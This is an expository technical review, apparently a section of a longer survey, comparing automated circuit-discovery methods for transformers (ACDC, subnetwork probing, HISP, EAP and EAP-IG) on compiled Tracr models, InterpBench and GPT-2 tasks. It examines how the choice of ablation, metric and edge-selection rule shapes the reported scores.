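Researchers found the reference circuits for the language tasks by hand, so a low AUC may reflect errors in those circuits. Conmy and colleagues therefore also ran their three algorithms on two tiny transformers whose circuits were known because a compiler had written the weights from short programs. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation, but with resample ablation, which Conmy and colleagues prefer, its AUC was 0.679 on one model and 0.200 on the other. Miller and colleagues later argued that the "known" circuits were correct for only one of the two ablations.

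### Programs compiled into transformers

The compiler Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) translates programs into transformers from RASP, a small language whose operations resemble the parts of a transformer. Tracr turns operations that work on each position separately, such as checking whether a token is "x", into MLPs. Operations that select positions by a rule and average a value over them become attention heads. Each variable in the program gets dimensions of the residual stream that nothing else uses.

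The x-proportion program outputs, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x":

1. Mark each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

For the input "x a c x", the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. In the compiled model, one MLP does the first step and one attention head does the other two. Tracr has to alternate attention and MLP layers, so the model also has an attention layer and an MLP that do nothing.

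The reverse program outputs a list backwards. For each position, it computes the mirror position (length − index − 1), selects that position and copies its token, as DeepMind's Tracr documentation shows. In a list of five tokens indexed from 0, position 0 copies from position 4.

Conmy and colleagues did not use KL divergence for these two models. The searches minimised the L2 (straight-line) distance between the circuit's output and the correct output. These are the AUCs for recovered edges:

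| Program | Search ablation | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x-proportion | Resample | **0.679** | 0.525 | **0.679** |
| Reverse | Resample | 0.200 | 0.193 | **0.577** |
| x-proportion | Zero | **1.000** | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| Reverse | Zero | **1.000** | 0.801 | 0.577 |

On the Tracr models, HISP ranks first or joint first with resample ablation, and ACDC ranks first with zero ablation. ACDC and SP both do much better with zero ablation here, although they mostly did worse with it on the language tasks.

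HISP's scores are the same under both ablations, as are its task-metric scores on the language tasks. This strengthens the suspicion that its two sets of runs shared a setting, so HISP's lead under zero ablation on the language tasks deserves little weight.

### An edge that carries only positions

In the x-proportion model, the attention head needs the marks, which it gets from the MLP. It also needs to know which positions come earlier, and it gets this from the input embeddings through a direct edge. The embeddings also contain the tokens themselves, but the head doesn't use them. Miller and colleagues' explanation depends on what each ablation does to this direct edge.

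Zero ablation destroys the positional information, so the head's queries and keys become zero and it attends equally to all positions. On "x a c x" it would output 2/5 everywhere, because the model adds a start marker and two of the five positions hold an "x". A search that uses zero ablation therefore has to keep the edge.

Resample ablation replaces the embeddings with those from another prompt, such as "a c x a". The tokens differ, but the third position has the same positional encoding in both prompts. The head still receives everything it uses, so the output stays the same. ACDC removes such an edge at any positive threshold.

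Conmy and colleagues' reference circuit, which is correct for zero ablation, includes the edge. An algorithm that searches with resample ablation therefore scores lower when it correctly leaves the edge out.

The effect is larger for the reverse program. *Reverse official*, in Miller and colleagues' auto_circuit library, documents two reference circuits for it, one with ten edges for zero ablation and one with two edges for resample ablation. The eight edges that appear only in the larger circuit compute each position's mirror position. This depends only on the list's length, and the library's test lists all have five tokens, so resampling doesn't change the values these edges carry. The two edges in the smaller circuit carry the tokens into the last attention head and the head's result to the output.

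This probably explains ACDC's AUC of 0.200. An algorithm that returns only those two edges recovers 20% of the ten-edge reference with no false positives. ACDC should not restore the other eight at any positive threshold, so the next point on the curve may be the full graph. Joining the two points with pessimistic steps gives an AUC of exactly 0.200. Conmy and colleagues count 15 edges in their reference, not ten, so the exact match could be a coincidence.

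They describe randomising the positional embeddings in the corrupted prompts because otherwise they did not recover components that depend only on position. With that change, resample ablation would also destroy the positional information, and the edges would matter again. The low AUCs suggest that the scored runs did not include this change.

Miller and colleagues repeated the test with ACDC and with modified versions of SP and HISP that score edges. All three searched with resample ablation or an approximation to it. They fell short of the original reference circuits but perfectly recovered the circuits for resample ablation on both programs, so they tied. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) also reports perfect recovery of two Tracr models. These tests are too easy to separate good algorithms when the reference circuits are based on the same ablation as the search.

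### Separating the ablation from the conversion

Miller and colleagues changed SP and HISP as well as the reference circuit. For these two algorithms, the 2023 comparison had counted every edge between two selected nodes, but the edge between two essential nodes may have no effect.

In the x-proportion model, for example, the working parts are the input, one MLP, one attention head and the output. If we ignore the split into queries, keys and values, six edges can connect these four nodes. The program uses four of them under zero ablation and three under resample ablation. The direct edges from the input and the MLP to the output are useless, because the output reads only what the head writes. An algorithm that selects exactly the right nodes still wrongly includes both of these edges, whatever its settings.

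Conmy and colleagues' scores for recovered nodes make it possible to separate the two effects, because they involve no conversion:

| Program | Search ablation | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x-proportion | Resample | 0.750 | 0.818 | **0.909** |
| Reverse | Resample | 0.312 | 0.375 | **0.750** |
| x-proportion | Zero | **1.000** | **1.000** | 0.909 |
| Reverse | Zero | **1.000** | **1.000** | 0.750 |

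With zero ablation, SP finds all the right nodes on both programs, but its edge scores are only 0.829 on x-proportion and 0.801 on reverse. The conversion therefore lowers its scores by 0.17 and 0.20. The mismatched ablation lowers its node scores by 0.18 and 0.63, so it hurts SP about as much as the conversion does on x-proportion and far more on reverse.

ACDC selects edges directly, so the conversion can't explain its poor edge scores with resample ablation. Its score drops by 0.32 on x-proportion and 0.80 on reverse when the search ablation doesn't match the reference. But ACDC's lead over SP with zero ablation comes entirely from the conversion, because the two are tied on nodes.

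### The same choices on trained models

Miller and colleagues also tested circuits from trained language models. They kept each circuit as its discoverers had described it and changed only how they measured its faithfulness.

The 87% that Wang and colleagues published for the IOI circuit comes from one particular procedure. They applied mean ablation to whole nodes and treated each token position separately, so a head stayed intact only at the positions where the circuit uses it. Resample ablation lowered this score, and other changes to the procedure moved it a long way:

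- Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. With separate token positions, the median was well above 100%, although this version fits Wang and colleagues' hypothesis best.
- Ablating at every token position, not just those outside the circuit, consistently lowered the scores.
- Using more prompts to compute the mean activations raised the score. Wang and colleagues used about seven per sentence template.

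Some procedures gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit preferred the wrong name.

Even the order of averaging matters. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. One can also compute the ratio for each prompt and then average the ratios. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. The first method gives 2/2.25, or 89%. The second averages 75% and 200%, which gives 138%.

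On the real IOI prompts, averaging the ratios also gave much higher scores. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero. Scores varied so much between prompts that Miller and colleagues think the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They also found higher scores for sentences where the repeated name comes first.

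When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the Docstring circuit did much better with mean ablation than with resample ablation. Its discoverers had used resample ablation on nodes. Miller and colleagues suggest that the discoverers would have trusted the circuit less if they had used resample ablation on edges, and more if they had used mean ablation on edges.

The most extreme case is Sports Players, a task in which the language model Pythia-2.8B has to name the sport an athlete plays. The test counts only football, baseball and basketball. With mean ablation of the whole model, accuracy falls to about 33%, the level of random guessing. With resample ablation, both the fully ablated model and the proposed circuit score 0%.

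This happens because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, so resampling removes the evidence for football and adds evidence for, say, baseball. A circuit can therefore score 0% even if it contains information about the right sport, because evidence for the wrong sport from outside the circuit may outweigh it. The researchers who proposed this circuit were also looking for where the model recalls the fact, not for a complete circuit.

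These experiments show that a circuit's score depends heavily on the procedure. Because none of them repeats a search, they don't show that an algorithm would find a different circuit or that two algorithms would swap ranks. For trained models, Miller and colleagues say only that other choices might have led researchers to a different circuit. The more direct evidence is ACDC's search on Docstring, which returned 98 edges with resample ablation and 177 with zero ablation.

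### Is a circuit undefined without an ablation?

Miller and colleagues conclude that the optimal circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until one also specifies the ablation and the metric. This is clearly right for the compiled models, even though anyone can read the reverse program and see how it works. The disagreement is over which task the circuit should perform. The ten-edge circuit contains what the model needs to reverse a list, and the two-edge circuit contains what it needs if the positions to copy from are already given.

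The choice of prompts matters as much as the ablation. If the lists had different lengths, resample ablation would disrupt the computation of the length, and a search would have to keep the edges involved. If the positional embeddings were randomised, it would also have to keep the edges that carry positions. Resample ablation leaves out whatever the prompts hold constant, so it doesn't always give the smaller circuit.

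The argument is harder to apply to trained models. In a Tracr model, an edge either carries something the program uses or it doesn't. An edge in GPT-2 small probably carries a mixture of constant and varying information, so removing it has a partial effect, and the circuit depends on the chosen threshold. Zero ablation is also more disruptive in a trained model, where most activations aren't already zero. A search that uses zero ablation may then keep an edge because it carries constant information, or only because removing it causes damage that has little to do with the task.

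For these reasons, I don't expect zero ablation to reveal the "full" circuit of a trained model as it does for a Tracr program. Miller and colleagues recommend it to researchers who want the IOI circuit to include the mechanism for deciding that a name comes next. That is a reasonable way to pose the question, but the resulting circuit may also contain other components.

Specifying the ablation also doesn't guarantee a single answer. Conmy and colleagues' OR gate has two equally small circuits that pass the same test, one for each head. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) argues that, in transformers more generally, preserving a behaviour does not single out one circuit, and that the measured overlap between circuits depends on the pruning threshold and the level of comparison.

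### InterpBench: trained models with known circuits

A better test would use trained models with known circuits. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 such models for *InterpBench*, 85 from Tracr programs and one from a simplified IOI circuit. They assigned each part of a program to a head or MLP in a new transformer and left some heads spare. During training, they replaced activations in both the program's model and the new one with values from another prompt, and penalised any difference between the two outputs. They also replaced the spare components' activations in the same way and penalised any change in the new model's output.

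This training uses resample ablation, so it only trains the spare components not to affect the output when their values come from another prompt. Gupta and colleagues point out that these components can still contribute a constant. Under resample or mean ablation, no single component outside a circuit changed more than 9% of a model's outputs, but under zero ablation, one such component changed every output of a model that compares the numbers of open and closed brackets. The problem with the positional edge therefore also occurs in trained models.

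Removing many components at once can also make a circuit fail a faithfulness test, even if researchers deliberately trained that circuit into the model. One of the models computes the proportion of "x" tokens, as the Tracr program does. When Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated every component outside its known circuit, no output was within 0.05 of the right value. About 84% were within 0.25, a large error for a number between 0 and 1. Training had changed only one of these components at a time, so it didn't prepare the model for losing all of them.

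Gupta and colleagues compared five algorithms on 16 of these models by their edge AUCs. They included SP in its original form and in a version that learns a mask for each edge. They also tested EAP, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of all edges at once, and EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages gradients over several steps to improve the estimate. The table shows how each compares with ACDC. The middle column gives the probability that a randomly chosen AUC from ACDC is higher than one from the other algorithm, counting ties as half:

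| Algorithm | Probability that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.099 |
| SP on edges | 0.541 | 0.028 |
| SP on nodes | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| EAP | 0.910 | 0.00006 |

ACDC, EAP-IG and SP on edges are close together at the top, followed by SP on nodes, with EAP clearly last. Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC beats both versions of SP and that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC. The second conclusion is too strong, because a p-value of 0.099 from 16 models doesn't show that two algorithms are equally good.

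ACDC's lead over SP on edges is significant while its slightly larger lead over EAP-IG is not, which looks odd. The reported test is the Mann–Whitney U test, but with 16 scores on each side, a probability of 0.541 would give a p-value of about 0.7. Most of the small p-values instead match the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two algorithms on the same model. If they come from that test, ACDC beat SP on edges fairly consistently, but by small margins. With ten pairwise comparisons in the paper, a p-value of 0.028 is still fairly weak evidence.

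In trained models, ACDC's probability of scoring higher than SP falls from 0.742 to 0.541 when SP selects edges itself instead of having its nodes converted to edges, so most of ACDC's advantage disappears. The paper's main result is that ACDC outperforms SP on nodes, which the 2023 comparison had left unclear, but much of that result comes from how edges are counted.

All five algorithms were tested on the same models and reference circuits, but they didn't all use the same search objective. ACDC and both versions of SP used KL divergence for the 14 classification tasks and L2 distance for the two numerical ones. EAP and EAP-IG used cross-entropy, which depends on the probability of the correct answer, for classification and mean absolute error for the numerical tasks. Gupta and colleagues don't specify which ablation the searches used. The ranking therefore can't show how the order would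 change with KL divergence, logit difference or another ablation.

EAP may have come last more because of these models than because of the algorithm. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect accuracy. Cross-entropy makes this worse, since its gradient shrinks towards zero as a model becomes certain of the right answer. The gradient of the logit difference doesn't shrink for this reason. EAP-IG may have done much better because it also takes gradients at points between the corrupted and the clean input, where the model may be less certain.

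Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test and expect algorithms that fail on it to fail on large language models too. EAP may be an exception. Lindner and colleagues warned that some methods might fail on compiled models because they rely on features that only real models have. They also advised treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement, because these models are simpler and easier to interpret than trained ones.

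## Edge attribution patching, with and without integrated gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) came last of the five algorithms on InterpBench, but the first published comparison had ranked it ahead of ACDC. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) proposed EAP as a fast substitute for ACDC's edge-by-edge tests and found that it recovered reference circuits better on two of three tasks. Plain EAP can't search with KL divergence, the objective with which ACDC had performed best. Hanna and colleagues removed this restriction with a variant, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). They also scored circuits by faithfulness instead of resemblance to a reference, and the two measures sometimes rank the algorithms differently.

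### Estimating every edge at once

Activation patching measures an edge's importance directly by running the model on the clean prompt, replacing that edge's activation with its corrupted value, and measuring how much the output changes. This takes a separate forward pass for every edge. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed using gradients to estimate all the effects at once. In GPT-2 XL, patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. The gradient estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which Nanda counts as a 30,000-fold reduction in computation.

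EAP applies this idea to edges. Let $L$ be a loss, such as the negated logit difference, and let $h_v$ be the input to node $v$ on the clean prompt. Patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ changes that input by $\delta = z'_u - z_u$, the corrupted output of $u$ minus its clean output. A Taylor expansion gives the new loss as

$$L(h_v + \delta) = L(h_v) + \delta^{T}\nabla_v L + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T} H\, \delta + \dots$$

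where $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. EAP keeps only the linear term, so an edge's score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{T}\,\nabla_v L$$

Suppose an edge carries a single number, which is 2.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is −0.4. The score is −1.5 × −0.4 = 0.6, so EAP predicts that patching this edge would lower the logit difference by 0.6. HISP makes the same kind of estimate for whole components.

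One backward pass is enough because a node's input is the sum of earlier nodes' outputs, so every edge into the same input shares the same gradient. GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges lead into 445 inputs. The two forward passes supply the clean and corrupted outputs, and multiplying their difference by the gradient gives each edge's score. Syed and colleagues average the scores over many pairs of prompts, sort the edges by absolute score and keep the top $k$.

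They overstate how fast ACDC's compute grows when they write that it is exponential in the number of nodes. ACDC tests each edge once, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. But the number of passes EAP needs doesn't grow with the number of edges.

### Why plain EAP can't use KL divergence

Let $P$ be the full model's distribution on the clean prompt and $Q$ the distribution being compared with it, with $\ell_t$ for the logit behind $Q(t)$. Differentiating the KL divergence gives

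$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}{\partial \ell_t} = Q(t) - P(t)$$

EAP takes its gradients on the clean prompt with nothing ablated. There $Q$ and $P$ are the same distribution, so the derivative of the KL divergence with respect to every token's logit is zero. By the chain rule, it is also zero for every activation in the model, so every edge scores zero and EAP can't rank them. The logit difference avoids this problem because its derivative is 1 for the "Mary" logit and −1 for the "John" logit, whatever the model's output is.

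Edges can be important even when their gradient is zero. KL divergence is at its minimum on the clean prompt, and near a minimum a function rises with the square of the distance. Suppose that moving an edge a fraction $t$ of the way to its corrupted value raises the divergence by $0.1\,t^2$. The slope at $t = 0$ is zero, but moving the edge all the way to its corrupted value raises the divergence by 0.1. All of that increase comes from the second-order term, which EAP drops.

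The problem comes from where EAP takes the gradient. Nanda's original version took it on the corrupted prompt and patched in clean activations. The model's output on the corrupted prompt differs from its clean output, so the divergence between them has a nonzero gradient. Syed and colleagues instead started from the clean prompt and patched in corrupted activations, so they used each task's own metric for EAP.

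### EAP against ACDC

Syed and colleagues tested EAP on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, using the earlier hand-made circuits as references. They ran ACDC twice on each task, once with the task metric and once with KL divergence. EAP had the highest ROC AUC on two tasks. ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the third, most likely Docstring, which was also ACDC's best task in the 2023 comparison.

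ACDC recovered the IOI circuit far worse with logit difference than with KL divergence, yet EAP succeeds on IOI using logit difference. ACDC's poor result therefore probably comes from combining logit difference with step-by-step removal, rather than from logit difference alone. Unlike ACDC, EAP scores every edge in the intact model and ranks edges by absolute score, so it can't drive up the logit difference through successive removals, and it doesn't discard an edge for working against the right answer.

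Syed and colleagues conclude that EAP outperforms all previous methods, but they did not run SP or HISP themselves. They relied on Conmy and colleagues' comparison, in which ACDC beat both only with KL divergence and resample ablation. Atkinson and Prakash note that SP and HISP seem to find circuits with a low loss on the task, while ACDC does not.

For IOI and Greater-Than, the inherited claim that EAP beats SP and HISP still looks reasonable. With resample ablation, ACDC with KL divergence scored higher on both tasks than SP or HISP did with either objective. If the two papers' runs are comparable, an algorithm that beats ACDC with KL divergence on these tasks also beats the other two. The same inference fails on Docstring, assuming that is where EAP lost to ACDC, because an AUC below ACDC's could be above or below SP's.

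### How good the estimates are

EAP does not seem to do well because it estimates the effects of patching accurately. Syed and colleagues compared its estimates with the true effects on the Docstring model, which was small enough for them to patch every edge, and found a weak match. The $R^2$ was 0.27, a correlation of about 0.52. The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, which they interpreted as EAP overstating effects by about a factor of two.

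Syed and colleagues examined the worst outliers by gradually moving each edge from its clean to its corrupted value. The logit difference changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so a straight line based on the starting slope overestimated the effect. These edges all came from the embeddings. Syed and colleagues suspect that a weighted average of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model, and that other edges are less affected. They recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which recovered the Docstring circuit better than EAP alone.

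An overestimate does limited harm because ACDC can remove the edge later, but ACDC can't restore an edge that EAP misses. Nanda made the same point about attribution patching in general, and presented the method as a way to generate hypotheses, to be followed by actual patching. *AtP* (2024) describes two ways the method misses important components. Attention can be saturated, so that a small change in a query or key has no effect although a large one would. A component can also have large positive and negative effects that nearly cancel in the gradient.

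More recent measurements suggest that the error depends heavily on the task. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimated and true effects for the five most important components in each of 14 combinations of model and task. Across these combinations, the average error varied from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. On GPT-2 it was 18% for IOI and 44% for Greater-Than. One head in the IOI circuit ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its estimated effect.

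Zhang and Wang trace most of this error to the layers after the patched component. The curvature of a neuron's activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network's response ($r = 0.04$), and correcting for the activation function's curvature made the estimates worse. They instead add the second-order term from the expansion above, which takes one more backward pass per component. When they split the patch into five small steps and corrected each, the error fell to 3% on IOI and 23% on Greater-Than. Their metric was the log probability of the correct token. In principle, the same correction would also give nonzero scores with KL divergence, because the second-order term doesn't vanish there.

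### Integrated gradients

Hanna and colleagues took their fix from work on which input tokens matter to a model's output. Integrated gradients, a method from that field, doesn't rely on the slope at one point. It averages the slope over a straight path from a baseline input to the real one. EAP-IG builds the path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. With $z'$ and $z$ for the two prompts' token embeddings and $m$ for the number of steps, the score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

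$$(z'_u - z_u)^{T}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

EAP-IG keeps EAP's clean and corrupted output terms but replaces the gradient on the clean prompt with the average gradient over $m$ blended prompts. In Hanna and colleagues' version of the IOI task, the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally". A blended prompt therefore has an embedding partway between "Sally" and "John" at that position, which corresponds to no actual word. With $m = 1$, the only input is the clean prompt, and EAP-IG is the same as EAP.

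The blended prompts also make KL divergence usable. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 84% on the clean prompt and 50% on a blended prompt. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the "Mary" logit is then 0.50 − 0.84 = −0.34, so the backward pass has a nonzero gradient to propagate to the edges. Only the last of the $m$ steps contributes nothing, because it is the clean prompt itself. Hanna and colleagues call this version EAP-IG-KL.

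The OR gate that ACDC, SP and HISP failed on shows how averaging changes the scores. In a simple version, the output is $a + b$, capped at 1, where $a$ and $b$ come from two heads. Both values are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

- EAP gives both edges a score of zero. The sum is 2, well above the cap, so a small change has no effect.
- Activation patching also gives both a score of zero. When one head drops to 0, the other still produces an output of 1.
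- EAP-IG with five steps tries $a = b = 0.2$, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The slope is 1 at the first two values and 0 at the rest, so each edge gets a score of 0.4.

EAP-IG detects both inputs, while the other two methods detect neither. Activation patching gives a score of zero here, so EAP-IG detects the inputs by estimating activation patching less accurately. Blending the prompts changes every activation in the model together, whereas activation patching changes one edge and holds the other inputs fixed. EAP-IG therefore measures something slightly different and may do better than activation patching where components back each other up.

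Hanna and colleagues' measurements fit this. EAP-IG's estimates were not consistently closer to the true patching effects than EAP's, and both methods' errors were far larger than the difference between the methods. EAP-IG's scores correlated more strongly with the true effects, above 0.8 on every task, but EAP matched the true order better when all edges counted equally. Since most of the 32,491 edges hardly matter, Hanna and colleagues also compared only the top-ranked edges. EAP-IG agreed better with activation patching for roughly the first 50.

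Integrated gradients can also estimate the effect of patching a single component, if the path changes only that component's activation instead of the whole prompt. This estimate approaches the true effect as the number of steps grows, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Zhang and Wang tested this form on attention heads, where ten steps cut the error from 18% to 3% on IOI, but only from 44% to 33% on Greater-Than. The method needs separate backward passes for every head, which they estimate would take 25 GPU-days per task for models with eight billion parameters or more.

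### From scores to a circuit

Building a circuit from the $n$ highest-scoring edges can leave it broken. For example, a high-scoring edge can't affect the output if it leads into a head with no selected outgoing edges. Before evaluating a circuit, Hanna and colleagues remove such dead ends and any nodes with no incoming edges, so the circuit can end up with far fewer than $n$ edges.

To avoid some of this they build circuits greedily from the output:

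1. Start with only the logits in the circuit.
2. List every unused edge that leads into a node already in the circuit.
3. Add the edge with the highest absolute score, together with the node it comes from.
4. Repeat until the circuit has $n$ edges.

Every node in the resulting circuit has a path to the output, but some may have no path from the input, so some pruning is still needed. Finding the best connected circuit exactly is probably NP-hard, which means an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

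The selection rule can matter as much as the scores. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares EAP-IG with EAP-GP, a later variant that bends the path to avoid regions where the gradient is flat. Switching from the top-$n$ rule to the greedy one raised the area under the faithfulness curve on IOI by 0.81 for EAP-IG and by 0.48 for EAP-GP. EAP-IG's area under the top-$n$ rule was 0.87 on the normally trained model. EAP-IG was ahead under both rules, but a comparison that used greedy selection for one method and top-$n$ for the other could easily rank them wrongly.

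### Six tasks on GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and activation patching on six tasks. Activation patching stands for what the two estimates would achieve with no approximation error. It isn't an upper limit, because it scores each edge on its own, and the best edges taken singly needn't make the best circuit. The last two columns give the full model's score on clean and corrupted prompts:

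| Task | Example and expected answer | Task metric | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | the Mary and John sentence: "Mary" | Logit difference | 3.80 | 0.03 |
| Gender-Bias | "The nurse said that": "she" | Logit difference | 0.88 | −3.22 |
| Greater-Than | a war that began in 1741: a later year | Probability difference | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| Capital–Country | "Tirana, the capital of": "Albania" | Logit difference | 6.12 | −6.72 |
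| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet": "are" | Probability difference | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| Hypernymy | "diamonds, and other": "gems" | Probability difference | 0.21 | −0.07 |

Hanna and colleagues ran all three methods with the task metric, and also ran EAP-IG and activation patching with KL divergence, making five searches per task. They greedily selected circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, and went up to 2,000 if none of these was faithful. They scored every circuit by the normalised task metric with resample ablation, so a score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than the full model does on the corrupted prompt.

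On IOI, activation patching with logit difference soon got above 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6. This lead did not appear with KL divergence. The ablation, the selection rule and the final score were all the same, so the search objective alone determined whether activation patching clearly beat its faster approximations. The objective mattered even though the procedure, unlike ACDC, does not remove edges in sequence.

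Activation patching also led on Gender-Bias, but by a smaller margin and only up to 500 edges. EAP and EAP-IG still scored above 0.8 on that task. Activation patching had no clear advantage on Greater-Than or Capital–Country. EAP-IG beat EAP by about 0.1 on small Greater-Than circuits and by at least 0.2 on Capital–Country circuits of every size.

The gap was largest on subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Many heads in these circuits had no incoming edges, and at 100 and 200 edges pruning left nothing. Even at 1,000 edges, pruning cut EAP's circuit to 807, compared with 916 for EAP-IG and 970 for EAP-IG-KL. One scoring error can account for much of EAP's failure. The edge from the embeddings to the first MLP is essential for this task, and every method except EAP gave it a high score.

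On Hypernymy, the gap between EAP-IG-KL and EAP kept growing with circuit size. By 2,000 edges, EAP-IG-KL's circuit was fully faithful, while EAP's was only halfway to full faithfulness. Neither version of activation patching did as well as EAP-IG-KL. The full model's probability difference on this task is only 0.28 higher on clean prompts than on corrupted ones, so a change of 0.028 in probability difference moves the normalised score by 10 points.

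The two tasks on which EAP did worst both use probability difference, but the metric is probably not the main cause. Its gradient shrinks when the model is already confident, and the model is far from confident on either task. Greater-Than also uses probability difference, with a much more confident model, and EAP came close to EAP-IG there. EAP more likely did badly because a single gradient on the clean input gives poor estimates of the importance of particular edges.

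With the task metric, EAP-IG equalled or beat EAP on all six tasks. It also beat EAP on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B wherever there was a visible difference, though Hanna and colleagues used only 100 examples per task and didn't run activation patching. They didn't see EAP's total failure on subject–verb agreement recur in the larger models, but they also didn't test the very small circuits.

### How much the path matters

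EAP-IG needs few steps, although integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 to be accurate. Hanna and colleagues tried from 2 to 50 steps on three of the tasks and found similar faithfulness for anything above two. They settled on five, so EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP. They suggest that the accuracy of the integrated gradients may not matter much for finding circuits, or that clean and corrupted prompts are close enough together for a few steps to suffice.

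If the steps in between matter so little, perhaps the two ends are enough. Nanda suggested this baseline, which averages the gradient on the clean prompt with the gradient on the corrupted prompt:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{T}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla_v L(s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla_v L(s')\right)$$

Here $s$ is the clean prompt and $s'$ the corrupted one. The baseline takes only one more backward pass than EAP and outperformed it. EAP-IG with five steps beat the baseline on only one task, subject–verb agreement. So most of EAP-IG's advantage over EAP seems to come from taking gradients at some input other than the clean prompt, rather than from following the path between the prompts closely.

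This average should work with KL divergence too. The gradient on the clean prompt is zero, but the one on the corrupted prompt isn't. In the earlier example, where removing an edge costs $0.1\,t^2$, suppose that blending the prompts moves only this edge. The estimates of its true cost are then:

| Method | Slopes averaged | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG, two steps | 0.1, 0 | 0.05 |
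| EAP-IG, five steps | 0.16, 0.12, 0.08, 0.04, 0 | 0.08 |
| Clean and corrupted average | 0, 0.2 | 0.10 |
| True cost | | 0.10 |

EAP-IG underestimates the effect because the points it samples include the clean prompt but stop just short of the corrupted one. In this simple case, it underestimates every edge by the same factor, which wouldn't affect the ranking. But real edges don't follow exact parabolas, and blending the prompts changes all the edges at once.

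A slower variant of EAP-IG that blends component outputs one layer at a time did about as well as the original in Hanna and colleagues' tests. The variant in Miller and colleagues' library, which blends all the outputs at once, did worse on every task except IOI, so a published score for "EAP-IG" can depend on which implementation produced it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* tests another path-based method, CEAP, whose circuits are more consistent with one another than EAP-IG's but not reliably more faithful.

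### Overlap and faithfulness as yardsticks

Syed and colleagues, like Conmy and colleagues, ranked algorithms by how well they recovered known circuits. Hanna and colleagues tested whether circuits that do well on this measure are also faithful. For each task, they took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the circuit researchers had found by hand. Its faithfulness was 51% for Greater-Than and 0% for IOI, so the IOI circuit did no better than the model on the corrupted prompt.

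This is possible because a node counts as recovered if any of its edges is in the circuit. A late head in GPT-2 small has more than 300 incoming edges, spread over its query, key and value inputs. If the circuit includes only one of them and the rest carry corrupted activations, the head counts as recovered but mostly processes the corrupted prompt. Overlap also weights every component equally, even though losing one crucial edge, such as the one from the embeddings to the first MLP, can ruin an otherwise good circuit.

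Overlap and faithfulness can also rank two methods in opposite orders. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuit overtook EAP-IG's in overlap with activation patching's circuit at about 250 edges. At that size, however, EAP's circuit had poor faithfulness, while those from EAP-IG and activation patching scored well.

On IOI, EAP-IG can also score very differently on overlap and faithfulness, since choosing the right heads is easier than choosing the right connections between them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, used EAP-IG to rank the attention heads of GPT-2 small and found that its top ten all belonged to the 26 heads of the reference circuit. But Hanna and colleagues' EAP-IG circuits for IOI never got much above 0.6 in faithfulness when they searched with logit difference.

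Node overlap partly predicts how well a circuit from one task works on another. Hanna and colleagues also ran circuits from nine tasks on each other's tasks, and the overlap between two circuits' nodes had a correlation of 0.86 with how faithful one was on the other's task. But much of this correlation comes from pairs of circuits that share almost nothing or almost everything. The Capital–Country and Hypernymy circuits have a node overlap of 0.58. The Hypernymy circuit scored 0.61 on Capital–Country, but the Capital–Country circuit scored only 0.2 on Hypernymy. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it couldn't have predicted this difference.

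### What a high faithfulness score can hide

A circuit can match the model's score, and so count as faithful, while leaving out some components that help and some that hurt, if their effects cancel out. Hanna and colleagues call a circuit complete if it isn't missing important components of either kind. This is partly why they select edges by absolute score. Selecting only edges that help would produce circuits that perform better but lack the negative heads.

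On Hypernymy, EAP-IG-KL reached full faithfulness and activation patching did not, although activation patching uses the true effects that EAP-IG-KL only approximates. Hanna and colleagues warn that the EAP-IG-KL circuit may have scored so high because it missed important heads that work against the right answer.

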